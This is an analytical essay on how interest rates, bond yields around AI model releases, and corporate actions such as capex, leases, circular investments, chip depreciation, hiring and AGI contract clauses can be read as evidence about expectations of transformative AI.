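Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that there are different kinds of economic growth, and the kind can matter a great deal. If AI only makes existing goods cheaper, an extra dollar will be worth less to a rich person in 2045 than it is today, but if AI also makes it possible to buy 20 more years of healthy life, people may want to save for that.

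Uncertainty can also hold safe rates down. Wachter and Wachter calculate how a 4% annual chance of one of their AI booms would affect asset prices. The table gives their results for investors with a risk aversion of 3, a common moderate value. The equity premium is the extra return investors expect from shares.

| AI's share of the economy | Safe real rate | Equity premium |
|---|---|---|
| No AI booms | 3.63% | 0.39% |
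| 8% (moderate scenario) | 3.81% | 0.42% |
| 39% (singularity scenario) | 4.18% | 1.00% |
| Whole economy | 4.16% | 3.53% |

In the last row, each boom nearly doubles consumption, which adds about 3.7 percentage points to expected annual growth. If that growth were certain, the safe rate would also rise by 3.7 points under the simple formula with θ at 1. In the model it rises by only half a point, because most years bring no boom and cautious people save for those years. The equity premium rises by about three points, because shares do best after a boom, when their owners are already rich and need the money least.

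If this is right, safe rates alone reveal little about expectations of AI, because the safe rate in the model is almost the same whether AI makes up 39% of the economy or all of it. The equity premium would be a better guide, but nobody can observe it directly, since it depends on the returns investors expect and not on those they have received. The model's premium is also unrealistically low when there are no booms, so changes in it are more informative than its level.

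### Bond yields when new models come out

Economists can also watch how bond yields change when news about AI arrives. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examine 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They follow US government bond yields from 30 trading days (about six weeks) before each release to 30 trading days after, and also use a shorter window of 15 trading days on either side.

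Bond yields fell around the model releases, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and the decline lasted for weeks. Yields on inflation-protected bonds also fell, so lower inflation expectations cannot be the whole explanation. Much of the decline came in the two or three weeks before a release, perhaps because some outsiders had already tried the models.

To test whether this was luck, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases. After adjusting for the many maturities they tested, they found that a result this extreme would occur by chance about 4% of the time with the shorter window and 13% with the longer one. The evidence is therefore fairly strong for the shorter window but only suggestive for the longer one. Sixteen of the 30 releases came in 2025, so many windows overlap and the estimates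 depend on how the economists separate them.

They then sorted the releases by how forecasts moved around each one on Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. The typical forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier for 17 releases and later for the other 13. Yields fell significantly only around the first group. This makes it more likely that investors were responding to AI and not to something else that happened in the same weeks.

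According to the simple formula, falling yields mean that investors came to expect slower growth or thought an extreme outcome less likely. The average release would have lowered expected annual growth by about 0.05 points, or the annual chance of extinction or unlimited abundance by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to 1.5 points for growth or 2.9 points for the chance of an extreme outcome. It is hard to believe that three years of better AI led investors to lower their forecasts of annual growth by 1.5 points, which is most of a rich country's normal growth.

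*Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), the first version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper, leaned towards the pessimistic interpretation. It covered 15 releases in 2023 and 2024 and found that yields fell by more than 0.12 points. The later version gives more space to explanations in which good news about AI lowers yields.

| Explanation | Why yields fall | Growth investors expect |
|---|---|---|
| Simple formula | People expect to be less rich, or think extremes less likely | Lower, or less extreme |
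| Unequal gains | Buyers of safe bonds expect to lose by AI | Higher |
| More saving | The gains go to wealthy people, who save more of them | Higher |
| Safer government debt | Faster growth brings in more tax | Higher |

Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron set out the last explanation in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. Official US budget estimates imply that if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points a year slower over the next decade, the government would lose $572 billion of revenue but save only $43 billion of mandatory spending, such as pensions. Faster growth would do the opposite. Kung, Lustig and Paron calculate that an extra 0.1 points of annual productivity growth would make the government's debt worth $1.3 trillion more and lower yields by about 0.7 points. The 0.09-point fall in yields they report for a fifteen-day window around 17 releases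 would then correspond to only about 0.013 points of extra growth a year.

That change of mind is much more plausible than the one the simple formula implies. But if US debt had become safer, the cost of insuring it against default should have fallen, and Andrews and Farboodi find no clear change in that cost. They also find that yields on company bonds fell along with government yields, although safer government debt should have lowered government yields the most. This evidence is imperfect, because AI news could have made the companies safer too.

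According to Andrews and Farboodi, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) finds that yields fall around the release of closed models but rise around the release of open ones, which anyone can download. Closed models may concentrate the profits from AI in a few companies, whereas open models may spread the benefits through lower prices. If so, the finding fits the two explanations based on inequality and saving better than it fits the fiscal one.

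Christensen and Rudebusch add up the changes in the natural rate in three-day windows around the same kind of AI news. Their four estimates of the rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points in those windows, although the rate rose by about a point overall. They call the overall rise a puzzle. News about government deficits explains perhaps a fifth of it, and news from Federal Reserve meetings explains none. AI could still have contributed, since investors also learn about it on many days when no lab releases a model. But a forecaster cannot assume from higher rates since 2020 that bond investors now share Silicon Valley's view of AI.

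The bond market therefore does not clearly confirm or contradict what firms seem to expect. Investors appear to think AI matters for the whole economy, because otherwise we would not expect a new chatbot to affect the price of government debt. It is unclear whether they expect AI to make most people richer.

### When spending moves the markets

Interest rates also respond to the spending itself. Wachter and Wachter put the five largest American spenders' capex at 2.4% of US GDP in 2026, compared with a peak of about 1.5% for telecommunications in the late 1990s. Companies that invest on this scale borrow more or lend less, which pushes rates up. Christensen and Rudebusch quote Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, who expects strong business investment in AI to raise rates and has modestly increased his estimate of the long-run rate. Kevin Warsh, the Federal Reserve's chair, argues that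 AI will hold down costs and inflation, which would leave room for lower rates.

If Barr is right, companies' spending on data centres could raise real rates even if no bond investor expects explosive growth. Treating the higher rates as independent support for the companies' expectations would therefore count that spending twice.

Share prices are even less independent. *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (Caballero, 2026) models how mistaken optimism about AI can permanently change the economy that investors are trying to value. AI capital does work that people used to do, so as it accumulates, more income goes to the owners of capital. These owners save a larger share of their income as they get richer, which lowers the interest rate and makes it worthwhile to maintain a larger stock of capital.

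Because of this feedback, the economy can settle in either of two states, one with little AI capital and low saving, and one with much more AI capital and high saving. Investors who price shares correctly will never move it from the first state to the second, because the returns don't justify the extra investment while AI capital is scarce.

Temporary optimism can do it. Suppose investors believe that AI capital will earn x percentage points a year more than it really will. Share prices rise, companies can raise money cheaply, and they build. The extra returns never appear, so investors slowly revise their belief:

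x at time t = x₀/(1 + h₀t)

Here x₀ is the initial error and h₀ is the initial rate at which investors learn. If investors start 4 points too optimistic and h₀ is 0.5 a year, the error shrinks to 2 points after two years and 1 point after six.

The outcome depends on how much capital companies have built when investors' optimism ends. Suppose the economy starts with 100 units of capital and can sustain the high state once it has 150. If optimism makes capital grow by 10% a year for five years, it reaches 161. Share prices then fall back to normal and investors who paid too much lose money, but the capital remains worth maintaining and wages stay higher. Interest rates rise during the boom and end up lower than before it. If the optimism ends after three years instead, capital has reached only 133 and the economy gradually returns to where it began.

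Caballero's model describes what could happen, and its numbers are illustrative. When applied to data centres, its weakest point may be how long the capital lasts. A fibre-optic cable laid in 1999 could still carry video in 2010, but most of the chips bought in 2026 will need replacing by about 2032. The boom's effects would last only if owners still wanted to replace their chips after the optimism had gone.

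Still, the model shows why high share prices are weak confirmation of firms' plans. High prices encourage firms to spend, the spending makes AI more capable and more widely available, and investors can then cite this progress as proof that the prices were right. Wachter and Wachter's long-run forecast relies on share prices, so it reflects any optimism in them.

### Nvidia, CoreWeave and OpenAI

Money can also circulate among a few companies when they invest in their own customers. Nvidia makes most of the chips used for AI, and CoreWeave, a cloud company, buys them and rents them out. In March 2025, as CoreWeave prepared to sell shares to the public, OpenAI agreed to pay it up to $11.9 billion for computing power over about five years. CoreWeave also issued $350 million of its shares to OpenAI. By September, further contracts had raised the total to as much as $22.4 billion.

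Nvidia already owned more than 5% of CoreWeave when it bought more shares in the company's public offering. In September 2025 it promised to pay for any capacity CoreWeave couldn't sell to other customers until April 2032, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion. That same month Nvidia, which had invested in OpenAI in 2024, signed a nonbinding letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion more as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems.

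| Company | Owned shares in | Bought or agreed to buy from |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | CoreWeave and OpenAI | CoreWeave |
| CoreWeave | Neither | Nvidia |
| OpenAI | CoreWeave | CoreWeave |

Such links can inflate the evidence. In an invented example, a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which pays it all to a cloud company for computing power. The cloud company then spends $6 billion of it on the chipmaker's chips. The developer can announce a $10 billion funding round, which looks like investors' confidence. The cloud company reports $10 billion of revenue, which looks like demand for AI, and $6 billion of capex. The chipmaker reports $6 billion of sales. These figures add up to $32 billion, but they all come from the chipmaker's original $10 billion, and no outside customer has paid for anything yet.

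The chipmaker's $10 billion investment also reveals less about its beliefs than the amount suggests. If the chips cost $1.5 billion to make, the chipmaker earns a $4.5 billion profit from selling them, so its stake in the developer costs it a net $5.5 billion. The deal then makes sense even if its managers think the stake is worth only 60% of the official price. This holds only if the chips would otherwise have gone unsold. During a shortage, another buyer would have taken them, so the stake costs the full $10 billion and the investment is better evidence of confidence.

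Nvidia defended its investments in a November 2025 memo to analysts, arguing that they were small compared with its revenue and that the companies it backed raised most of their money from other investors and sold mostly to outside customers. There are also ordinary business reasons for such deals. A developer has to pay for computing power long before its customers pay for the resulting products, and a chipmaker may be better able than a bank to judge whether those products will sell. Nvidia's promise to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity makes CoreWeave a safer borrower, so it can build sooner.

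These are good reasons. Buying shares in a customer is also less dangerous to the customer than lending it money, as Lucent and Nortel did with telecommunications carriers, because a fall in its share price does not make it bankrupt. But CoreWeave has also borrowed heavily from others, and those lenders expect repayment whatever happens to OpenAI.

Amazon plays two of the three roles, since it designs AI chips and runs the cloud that uses them. It also owns part of Anthropic, which buys its computing power. In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon's profit included a $9.5 billion pre-tax gain on that stake because new investors had valued Anthropic more highly. Wachter and Wachter's 2027 estimate for Amazon rests partly on Anthropic's commitments, so some of the optimism they infer from Amazon's spending is that of Anthropic, a company Amazon has helped to finance.

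Because of these links, the companies would also suffer losses at the same time. If OpenAI could not pay for its computing power, CoreWeave would lose a major customer and might stop buying chips. Nvidia would then lose sales, and its stakes in both companies would fall in value, just as it had to start paying for CoreWeave's unused capacity.

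## Which corporate actions are usable forecasting signals?

When Nvidia, CoreWeave and OpenAI invest in and buy from one another, one company's optimism can show up in the accounts of all three. A forecaster therefore has to decide how much weight to give each corporate action.

### Four tests of a signal

An action is good evidence that a firm expects transformative AI if it passes four tests. It should cost the firm a lot if the expectation is wrong. It should be hard to reverse, since a firm that can cancel next month has committed itself to very little. It should be independent of the signals the forecaster has already counted. And the firm should be much more likely to take it if it expects transformative AI than if it expects AI to grow like an ordinary successful technology.

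The likelihood ratio measures how well an action passes the last of these tests. It is the probability of the action if the firm expects transformative AI, divided by its probability if the firm expects ordinary growth. High costs and irreversibility help mainly by raising this ratio, because they discourage firms that don't expect transformative AI from acting as if they did. But an expensive, binding action can still have a ratio close to 1. A company that expected only strong cloud sales would also sign a ten-year power contract for a data centre. OpenAI's training pauses were costly too, but a company might pause after an embarrassing incident whatever it expected from AI.

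Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20% probability, or odds of 1 to 4, that a firm's managers expect transformative AI. Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio. The probabilities below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for real firms.

| Action | Probability if the firm expects transformative AI | Probability if it expects ordinary growth | Likelihood ratio | Estimate after seeing the action | Estimate if the firm does not act |
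|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 27% | 6% |
| Rare | 30% | 5% | 6 | 60% | 16% |

A common action might be a hyperscaler raising its capex in 2026. A rare one might be a company closing a profitable division because it expects AI to replace the division's product within five years. Most firms that expect transformative AI would not do this, but hardly any other firms would, so it would be strong evidence that the company expects transformative AI.

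The last column shows the opposite pattern. The forecaster's estimate barely changes if a firm does not take the rare action, but falls to 6% if it does not take the common one. Another rise in a hyperscaler's capex is therefore weak evidence that its managers expect transformative AI. A refusal to join the build-out would have been fairly strong evidence that they don't, unless they had a good reason to wait.

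Whether signals are independent matters because several small updates can add up to a large one. Suppose a firm announces higher capex, orders chips, leases buildings, buys electricity and hires construction managers. If these five actions were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, they would raise an estimate of 20% to 65%. But if they all follow from a single decision to build a data centre, they count as one signal, and the estimate should rise only to 27%.

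### What a firm believes and whether it is right

A forecaster who knows what managers expect must still judge how likely they are to be right. Suppose the forecaster gives transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving within ten years, and thinks managers would have a one-half chance of expecting it if it is coming and a one-sixth chance if it isn't. These figures are consistent with the 20% starting estimate above. Seeing the rare action then raises the probability that the firm expects transformative AI from 20% to 60%, but raises the probability that it will arrive only from 10% to 17.5%. Seeing the common action raises the probability of arrival to about 11%. If managers were equally likely to expect transformative AI whether or not it was coming, the forecast would stay at 10% even if they published their exact beliefs.

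Managers' statements about future investment predict their firms' spending fairly reliably. *ChatGPT and Corporate Policies* used a language model to score what managers told analysts on earnings calls about future investment. In an earlier version, which covered calls from 2006 to 2020, the model chose one of five answers, from a substantial decrease to a substantial increase, according to a Becker Friedman Institute summary. In the February 2025 version, which covered 74,429 calls, a firm whose score was one standard deviation higher invested an additional 0.51% of its assets in total over the next nine quarters, or $510 million for a firm with $100 billion of assets.

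Those firms' shares rose around the time of the call and then did badly. A score one standard deviation higher went with returns 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points lower in the following quarter. Managers and shareholders may have been too optimistic. But firms also invest more when investors are willing to accept low returns, in which case low returns should follow even if nobody has made a mistake.

Research on managers' forecasts gives better evidence of error. *Expectations and Investment* (2016), by Nicola Gennaioli, Yueran Ma and Andrei Shleifer, used a survey of American chief financial officers and found that their expectations of profit growth helped to predict how much their firms would invest. The officers' mistakes were also predictable, because they tended to be too optimistic after high profits and too pessimistic after low ones.

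Robin Greenwood and Samuel Hanson found a similar pattern in *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment* (2015), a study of ships that carry cargoes such as coal and grain. Owners ordered more ships when earnings were high, and the returns on those ships were poor. Owners seemed to overestimate how long high earnings would last and underestimate how many ships competitors were ordering. Suppose a new ship would earn $10 million a year at today's rates, but each new ship lowers every ship's earnings by $0.5 million. If ten owners each order a ship and ignore the other nine orders, each will expect to earn $9.5 million a year from it but will get $5 million.

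The AI build-out has the features that caused trouble in shipping. Current profits are high, new capacity takes a year or more to build, and several companies are building at once. Forecasters should therefore be most sceptical of managers' expectations about returns after a very good year, such as the one in which Alphabet's cloud division more than tripled its operating profit.

People who overestimated AI progress have recently been less wrong than people who underestimated it. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically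 took six to 18. Superforecasters thought that OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined $90 billion of yearly revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies were already earning at a yearly rate of $100 billion in July.

This is only limited evidence that the people who run AI companies forecast well, because someone who is always optimistic will look like a good forecaster in any period of rapid progress. Eighteen months is too short to separate skill from temperament, and some leaders did much worse than the group. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, recalls that Musk predicted in April 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human around the end of 2025. In August 2026, Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. His company xAI has built some of the world's largest data centres, so willingness to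 spend does not guarantee accurate timelines.

How accurate company leaders' forecasts look also depends on what they are compared with. Todd relies largely on benchmarks and revenue. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google on the length of the tasks that AI completes in real research work. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times those observed at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. Todd also notes that most forecasters, himself included, were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Company leaders' record is therefore better evidence about how fast models improve than about how soon they will transform the economy.

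### Capital spending plans

Capex guidance is a good forecast of spending within the year. Wachter and Wachter's June 2026 paper collected 2026 spending forecasts of $200 billion for Amazon, $180 billion for Alphabet, $175 billion for Microsoft and $135 billion for Meta. The October guidance was 4–7% higher in total. But guidance does poorly on the other tests. A company can lower it before placing orders, several companies respond to the same customers, and all of them would be spending heavily even if they expected only a very profitable cloud business.

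A revision to a company's spending guidance can be more informative than the total if an outsider subtracts the parts that have ordinary explanations. Suppose a company raises its guidance by $20 billion, with $8 billion due to higher component prices and $9 billion due to newly signed customer contracts. Only the remaining $3 billion could reflect a change in the company's own expectations.

Capex also leaves out computing power that a company rents from others. Meta's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note in its first-quarter accounts, lists $237.7 billion of non-cancelable contracts, mostly for outside cloud capacity, servers, data centres and consumer hardware. About $90 billion falls due in 2026 and 2027, and the remaining 62% falls due later. These obligations are much harder to reverse than a forecast.

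*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), gives corporate investment a prominent place, treating it as an implicit forecast by companies with money at stake. It compares the more than $300 billion a year that large technology firms were investing with the roughly $500 million that Cyc, the most ambitious single project of the 1980s AI boom, received over a decade. The comparison shows how much more money is now at risk, but Cyc was one research project, whereas today's data centres also serve paying customers.

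The review warns that this evidence is partly circular. The firms that invest the most are often those that make the boldest predictions, so their forecasts and spending reinforce each other and are not independent evidence. Sarma and colleagues add that firms may spend because they fear a competitor will reach transformative AI first or, in the case of a few very rich companies, because no other investment is as attractive.

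Even so, their table of signals rates capital investment as one of the most robust, alongside trends in computing power and the general shift towards earlier forecasts. It rates predictions of a specific date lowest. They explain that the ratings reflect how consistent and independent a signal is, not how accurately it predicts dates. The high rating for capital investment is reasonable for consistency, since spending has risen every year since 2023, but it is hard to reconcile with their own warning about independence.

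Forecasts can also change what they predict. Moore's law began as an observation that the number of components on a chip was doubling regularly, and became a timetable that chip companies planned around because none wanted to fall behind. Spending forecasts could have a similar effect. If a chip supplier expands because analysts forecast $1.5 trillion of capex in 2027, and cloud companies can then buy more chips, the forecast will turn out more accurate than if the supplier had not expanded.

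### Leases and the right to leave

A company that signs a binding 20-year lease on a data centre makes a larger commitment than one that can leave after four years. Meta appears to have made the smaller kind of commitment with its Hyperion data centre in Louisiana. Meta (2025) says it will lease the $27 billion campus from a joint venture for an initial four years, with options to extend. Leases on this scale typically run at least ten years, according to the property news site Bisnow. An outsider might conclude that Meta doubts it will need the campus for long.

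But leaving could be expensive. For the first 16 years, Meta guarantees part of the campus's value, and it may have to make a capped payment to the venture if it doesn't renew. For a similar campus in El Paso, Texas, Meta (2026) puts the development cost at about $14 billion and the guaranteed value, which declines over time, at about $13 billion. If Meta leaves and the conditions of the guarantee are met, it pays at most the difference between the guaranteed value and what the property is then worth.

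Suppose the guaranteed value has fallen to $11 billion when Meta can first leave. The market values below are invented.

| Situation after four years | Market value of the campus | Most that Meta would have to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Meta no longer needs it, but other companies do | $12bn | Nothing |
| Demand for AI is much weaker than expected | $6bn | $5bn |
| Demand for AI has collapsed | $2bn | $9bn |

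Meta can therefore leave cheaply if its own plans change while other companies still want data centres, but not if the whole AI industry disappoints. The four-year term mainly protects Meta against choosing the wrong site or design, so reading it as doubt about AI would be a mistake.

The guarantee also affects what we can learn from the lenders. In El Paso, it is initially slightly larger than the venture's $12.5 billion of debt, so lenders can rely largely on Meta's ability to pay and have less reason to study the demand for AI. Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reports that the guarantee at Hyperion set off a bidding war among lenders. It also reports that the arrangement keeps the debt off Meta's books, which would give Meta a reason to choose it whatever the company expected from AI.

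Most of Meta's lease commitments are for leases that have not started. At the end of March 2026, these totaled $182.9 billion, with terms of between just over one year and 30 years. Microsoft's equivalent total more than doubled in nine months, from $92.7 billion to $196.6 billion. These totals would be more useful if the companies also published what it would cost to end the leases at each date, because a company that can end a $10 billion lease for $1 billion has only $1 billion at risk.

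Meta's decision on whether to renew will be more informative than the original contract, because Meta will know much more about demand for AI by then. The El Paso data center should begin operating in 2028, so Meta will probably have to choose around 2032. Its choice will show whether it expects to need the capacity for several more years.

### How long the chips will last

Companies also have to state how long they expect their equipment to be useful, because they spread its cost over those years. A company with $100 billion of servers records a cost of $20 billion a year if it assumes they will last five years and $16.7 billion if it assumes six.

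In January 2025, Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers and networking equipment from six years to five, citing the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI. In the same month, Meta lengthened the assumed life of most of its servers to five and a half years. Both companies had seen the same progress in AI and were about to raise their spending.

It is unclear whether assuming a longer or shorter useful life for AI chips would indicate higher expectations for AI. A company that expects much better chips soon should assume that its current ones will quickly become obsolete. But a company that expects enormous demand for AI may think that customers will still pay to use old chips. These effects work against each other, so the likelihood ratio is probably close to 1.

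Companies also have a reason to prefer long depreciation lives, which raise reported profits in the years after a purchase. The investor Michael Burry argued in November 2025 that the large technology companies would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. He may be right about some chips and wrong about others. Rents for four- and five-year-old chips would be better evidence, because they come from actual transactions. Oracle renewed or resold expiring contracts at a 20% premium, which showed that older capacity was still scarce, but we can't infer from a shortage in 2026 what the same chips will earn in 2030.

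### Suppliers that build new factories

Chip and turbine factories take years to build and longer to pay for themselves, so a supplier's decision to build one can reveal what demand it expects well into the 2030s, after its current orders have run out.

TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips. In January 2026, it planned to spend $52–56 billion that year, about a third more than the roughly $41 billion it spent in 2025. Its chief executive, C. C. Wei, told analysts that he was nervous about the sum because building carelessly would be a disaster for the company. Wachter and Wachter expected capex at the five large American spenders to grow faster, almost doubling over the same year.

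TSMC may be cautious because it doubts the boom will last, but it has other reasons for caution. It has few rivals in advanced chips, so it has little need to build early to keep customers, and it can charge more when chips are scarce. Real options theory also predicts caution from a firm with very durable and specialised factories, even if its managers are optimistic. If TSMC nevertheless began to expand as fast as its customers, that would be stronger evidence of high expectations than the same growth at a cloud company.

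Makers of gas turbines, which many developers want for powering data centres, have been even more cautious. In December 2025, GE Vernova planned to raise its yearly production from 20 gigawatts in mid-2026 to 24 gigawatts by 2028. It already had orders and reservations for about 80 gigawatts, or four years of production at the lower rate. Manufacturers remember the early 2000s, when demand collapsed after American power companies had ordered far too many turbines.

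An investment is a stronger signal of a firm's expectations when more of its payback depends on customers who have not yet ordered. Suppose new production lines take two years to build and need eight years of sales to pay for themselves. If existing orders fill the first two years of sales, the maker is betting on demand in the other six. If customers have paid deposits that cover most of the cost, the maker is risking little on future demand.

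That bet is on electricity demand in general, because utilities also buy turbines to replace coal plants and supply new factories, and a turbine can run for decades after a data centre has closed. A chip factory that can make only AI chips depends much more directly on AI. But suppliers learn about AI mainly from their customers' orders, so a forecaster should not count a supplier's expansion as independent evidence if it only reflects the hyperscalers' plans. During the fibre-optic boom, network equipment makers similarly expanded on the strength of their customers' plans.

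### Hiring and training

Firms outside the AI industry may reveal more about their expectations through the people they stop training than through the equipment they buy. Suppose a law firm loses $60,000 a year on a new lawyer for three years, then gains $50,000 a year for ten. Ignoring interest, it spends $180,000 to earn $500,000. The firm should still hire if it thinks there is less than a 64% chance that AI will take over the work just as the training ends.

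A profitable firm with growing demand that stops hiring trainees may hold a strong belief about AI in the next few years. But today's models may already do some of a junior lawyer's work, which would make trainees less valuable even without further progress. Firms also cut hiring when interest rates rise or when they have recruited too many people, and executives may prefer to tell shareholders that AI was the reason. Hiring is also easy to resume, so a freeze of a few months commits the firm to very little.

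A fall in total job advertisements could reflect either a recession or expectations about AI. A better measure would compare a firm's hiring of trainees with its hiring of experienced staff in the same occupation. A recession would tend to reduce both, whereas a firm that expects AI to replace the work in five years should cut trainee hiring first and may keep recruiting people who are productive immediately.

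### What developers choose to teach their models

In a December 2025 essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel applied revealed preference to research spending. AI developers were paying large sums for reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks where a model practises and is scored automatically. Many trained models in particular skills, such as using a web browser or a spreadsheet. Human workers don't need to rehearse every program in advance because they learn on the job. Patel argued that most of this preparation is a waste of money if models will soon learn that way too, and that artificial general intelligence is not close if they won't.

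The argument uses the right kind of evidence, since it rests on how developers would behave if they held the belief they profess. But it is weak because training can pay for itself quickly. Suppose a set of spreadsheet tasks costs $10 million and adds $2 million a month in profit. A developer that is certain a model able to learn anything on the job will arrive in a year should still buy the tasks, because they will have earned $24 million by then.

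Amodei gave another reply when Patel interviewed him in February 2026. He sees such environments as a way to reach general ability, rather than to cover every skill separately. Early language models generalised poorly from a narrow range of text, and later ones did much better after training on a broad sample of the internet. He expects practice on a broad range of tasks to have the same effect. On this view, spending on many specific tasks is not evidence against general ability.

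Others reply that developers need only teach models to do AI research, and the models will then work out how to learn on the job. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem researchers have worked on for decades without success. He also notes that a model doesn't need to practise making presentation slides to automate AI research. The second point is a good one, but developers may train models to make slides simply because customers will pay for that.

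Later evidence supports both sides. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems in mathematics. These are hardly tasks that models had rehearsed, and in a December 2024 survey the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem of that kind only around 2054. But computers can often check answers in mathematics, which makes it well suited to this kind of training. We would expect the large gap Naam found between benchmarks and everyday research work if models learned best where developers could build good practice tasks.

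Total spending on environments therefore cannot settle the question, but contract length might help. A developer that buys next quarter's tasks is serving present customers, while one that signs a non-cancellable five-year contract for new tasks in every profession probably doesn't expect models to start learning those jobs by themselves within two years. If developers' spending on task-specific training fell while their models kept improving at unfamiliar work, that would be evidence against Patel's conclusion.

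### Clauses about artificial general intelligence

Some contracts mention artificial general intelligence (AGI). Microsoft's original rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI, and OpenAI's board could decide when the company had reached it. A new agreement in October 2025 required an independent panel of experts to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft secured rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including models developed after AGI, and would keep its share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel confirmed AGI.

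If we knew the price of a clause like this, we could infer something about how likely each company thinks AGI is. Suppose the arrival of AGI during a contract would cost a cloud company $200 billion, and it gives up $10 billion in other terms to remove the clause. If both sides care only about expected value, the cloud company must think the probability is at least 5%, and the developer, which accepts the $10 billion, must think it is at most 5%. The company that insists on removing the clause may therefore be the one that thinks AGI is more likely.

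Outsiders can almost never see the price of an AGI clause, because the two sides negotiate many terms at once. Microsoft's 2025 agreement with OpenAI also covered OpenAI's new corporate structure and its commitment to buy $250 billion of cloud services. Lawyers also include clauses about events they think very unlikely, since a few sentences take little effort to write and can prevent an expensive dispute. The contract's definition of AGI may also have little to do with transformative AI. The Information reported in December 2024 that the two companies had earlier defined AGI as systems that could generate about $100 billion in profit, which a very successful software company could earn without transforming the economy.

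### Share-offering documents

When a company sells shares to the public in the United States, investors can sue over false or misleading statements in its offering documents. Executives therefore have more reason to be careful in them than on a podcast, so offering documents such as Anthropic's from 2026 are a useful addition to interviews.

Careful statements can be uninformative because companies list every serious danger they can think of to protect themselves from lawsuits. A company's lawyer might recommend warning both that AI could harm humanity and that demand could collapse, even if its managers expected neither.

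Financial commitments are harder to fake. Suppose a developer earns $40 billion a year and has promised to pay $100 billion a year for computing power from 2028, with no right to cancel. If it plans to pay from its own revenue, it must expect that revenue to reach at least two and a half times its current level, and more to cover salaries and other costs. If it could instead cancel for a $5 billion fee, or if new investors would cover the difference, it would not need to expect that growth. A forecaster reading Anthropic's documents should therefore start with its purchase commitments and cancellation rights, and compare them with Amodei's stated reluctance to buy as much computing power as his technical forecasts might seem to justify.

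### Signals compared

The table applies the tests to each kind of action. The measurements in the last column would be better mainly because they filter out motives unrelated to transformative AI. Companies already publish some of the figures, but many would have to come from surveys, regulators or voluntary disclosure.

| Signal | What it could show | Main confounder | Better measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
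| Capex guidance | Expected demand for computing power over the next few years | Customer orders, component prices and fear of rivals | Changes in guidance that orders and prices do not explain |
| Long leases | Confidence that demand will last | Exit rights, guarantees and accounting advantages | The cost of leaving at each date, and later decisions to renew |
| Purchase commitments | The revenue growth a company needs in order to pay | Cancellation rights and money from investors | Payments it cannot avoid, compared with present revenue |
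| Assumed chip lifetimes | Expected progress in chips or demand for old ones | The two effects work in opposite directions, and long lives raise profits | Rents and retirement dates of older chips |
| Suppliers' new factories | Expected demand in the 2030s | Order backlogs, customer deposits and buyers outside AI | Capacity built at the supplier's own risk, beyond existing orders |
| Hiring | Belief that AI will soon replace particular kinds of work | Recessions, earlier over-hiring and the abilities of today's AI | Trainees compared with experienced staff in the same occupation |
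| Task-specific training | Doubt that models will soon learn on the job | Quick profits, and hopes that broad practice produces general ability | Length of contracts, and the share of research spent on general learning |
| AGI clauses | The probability that each side gives to AGI | Cheap legal protection and narrow definitions | What each side gave up to add or remove the clause |
| Share-offering documents | Plans and risks that executives will defend in court | Standard legal warnings | Binding commitments, and changes between successive filings |
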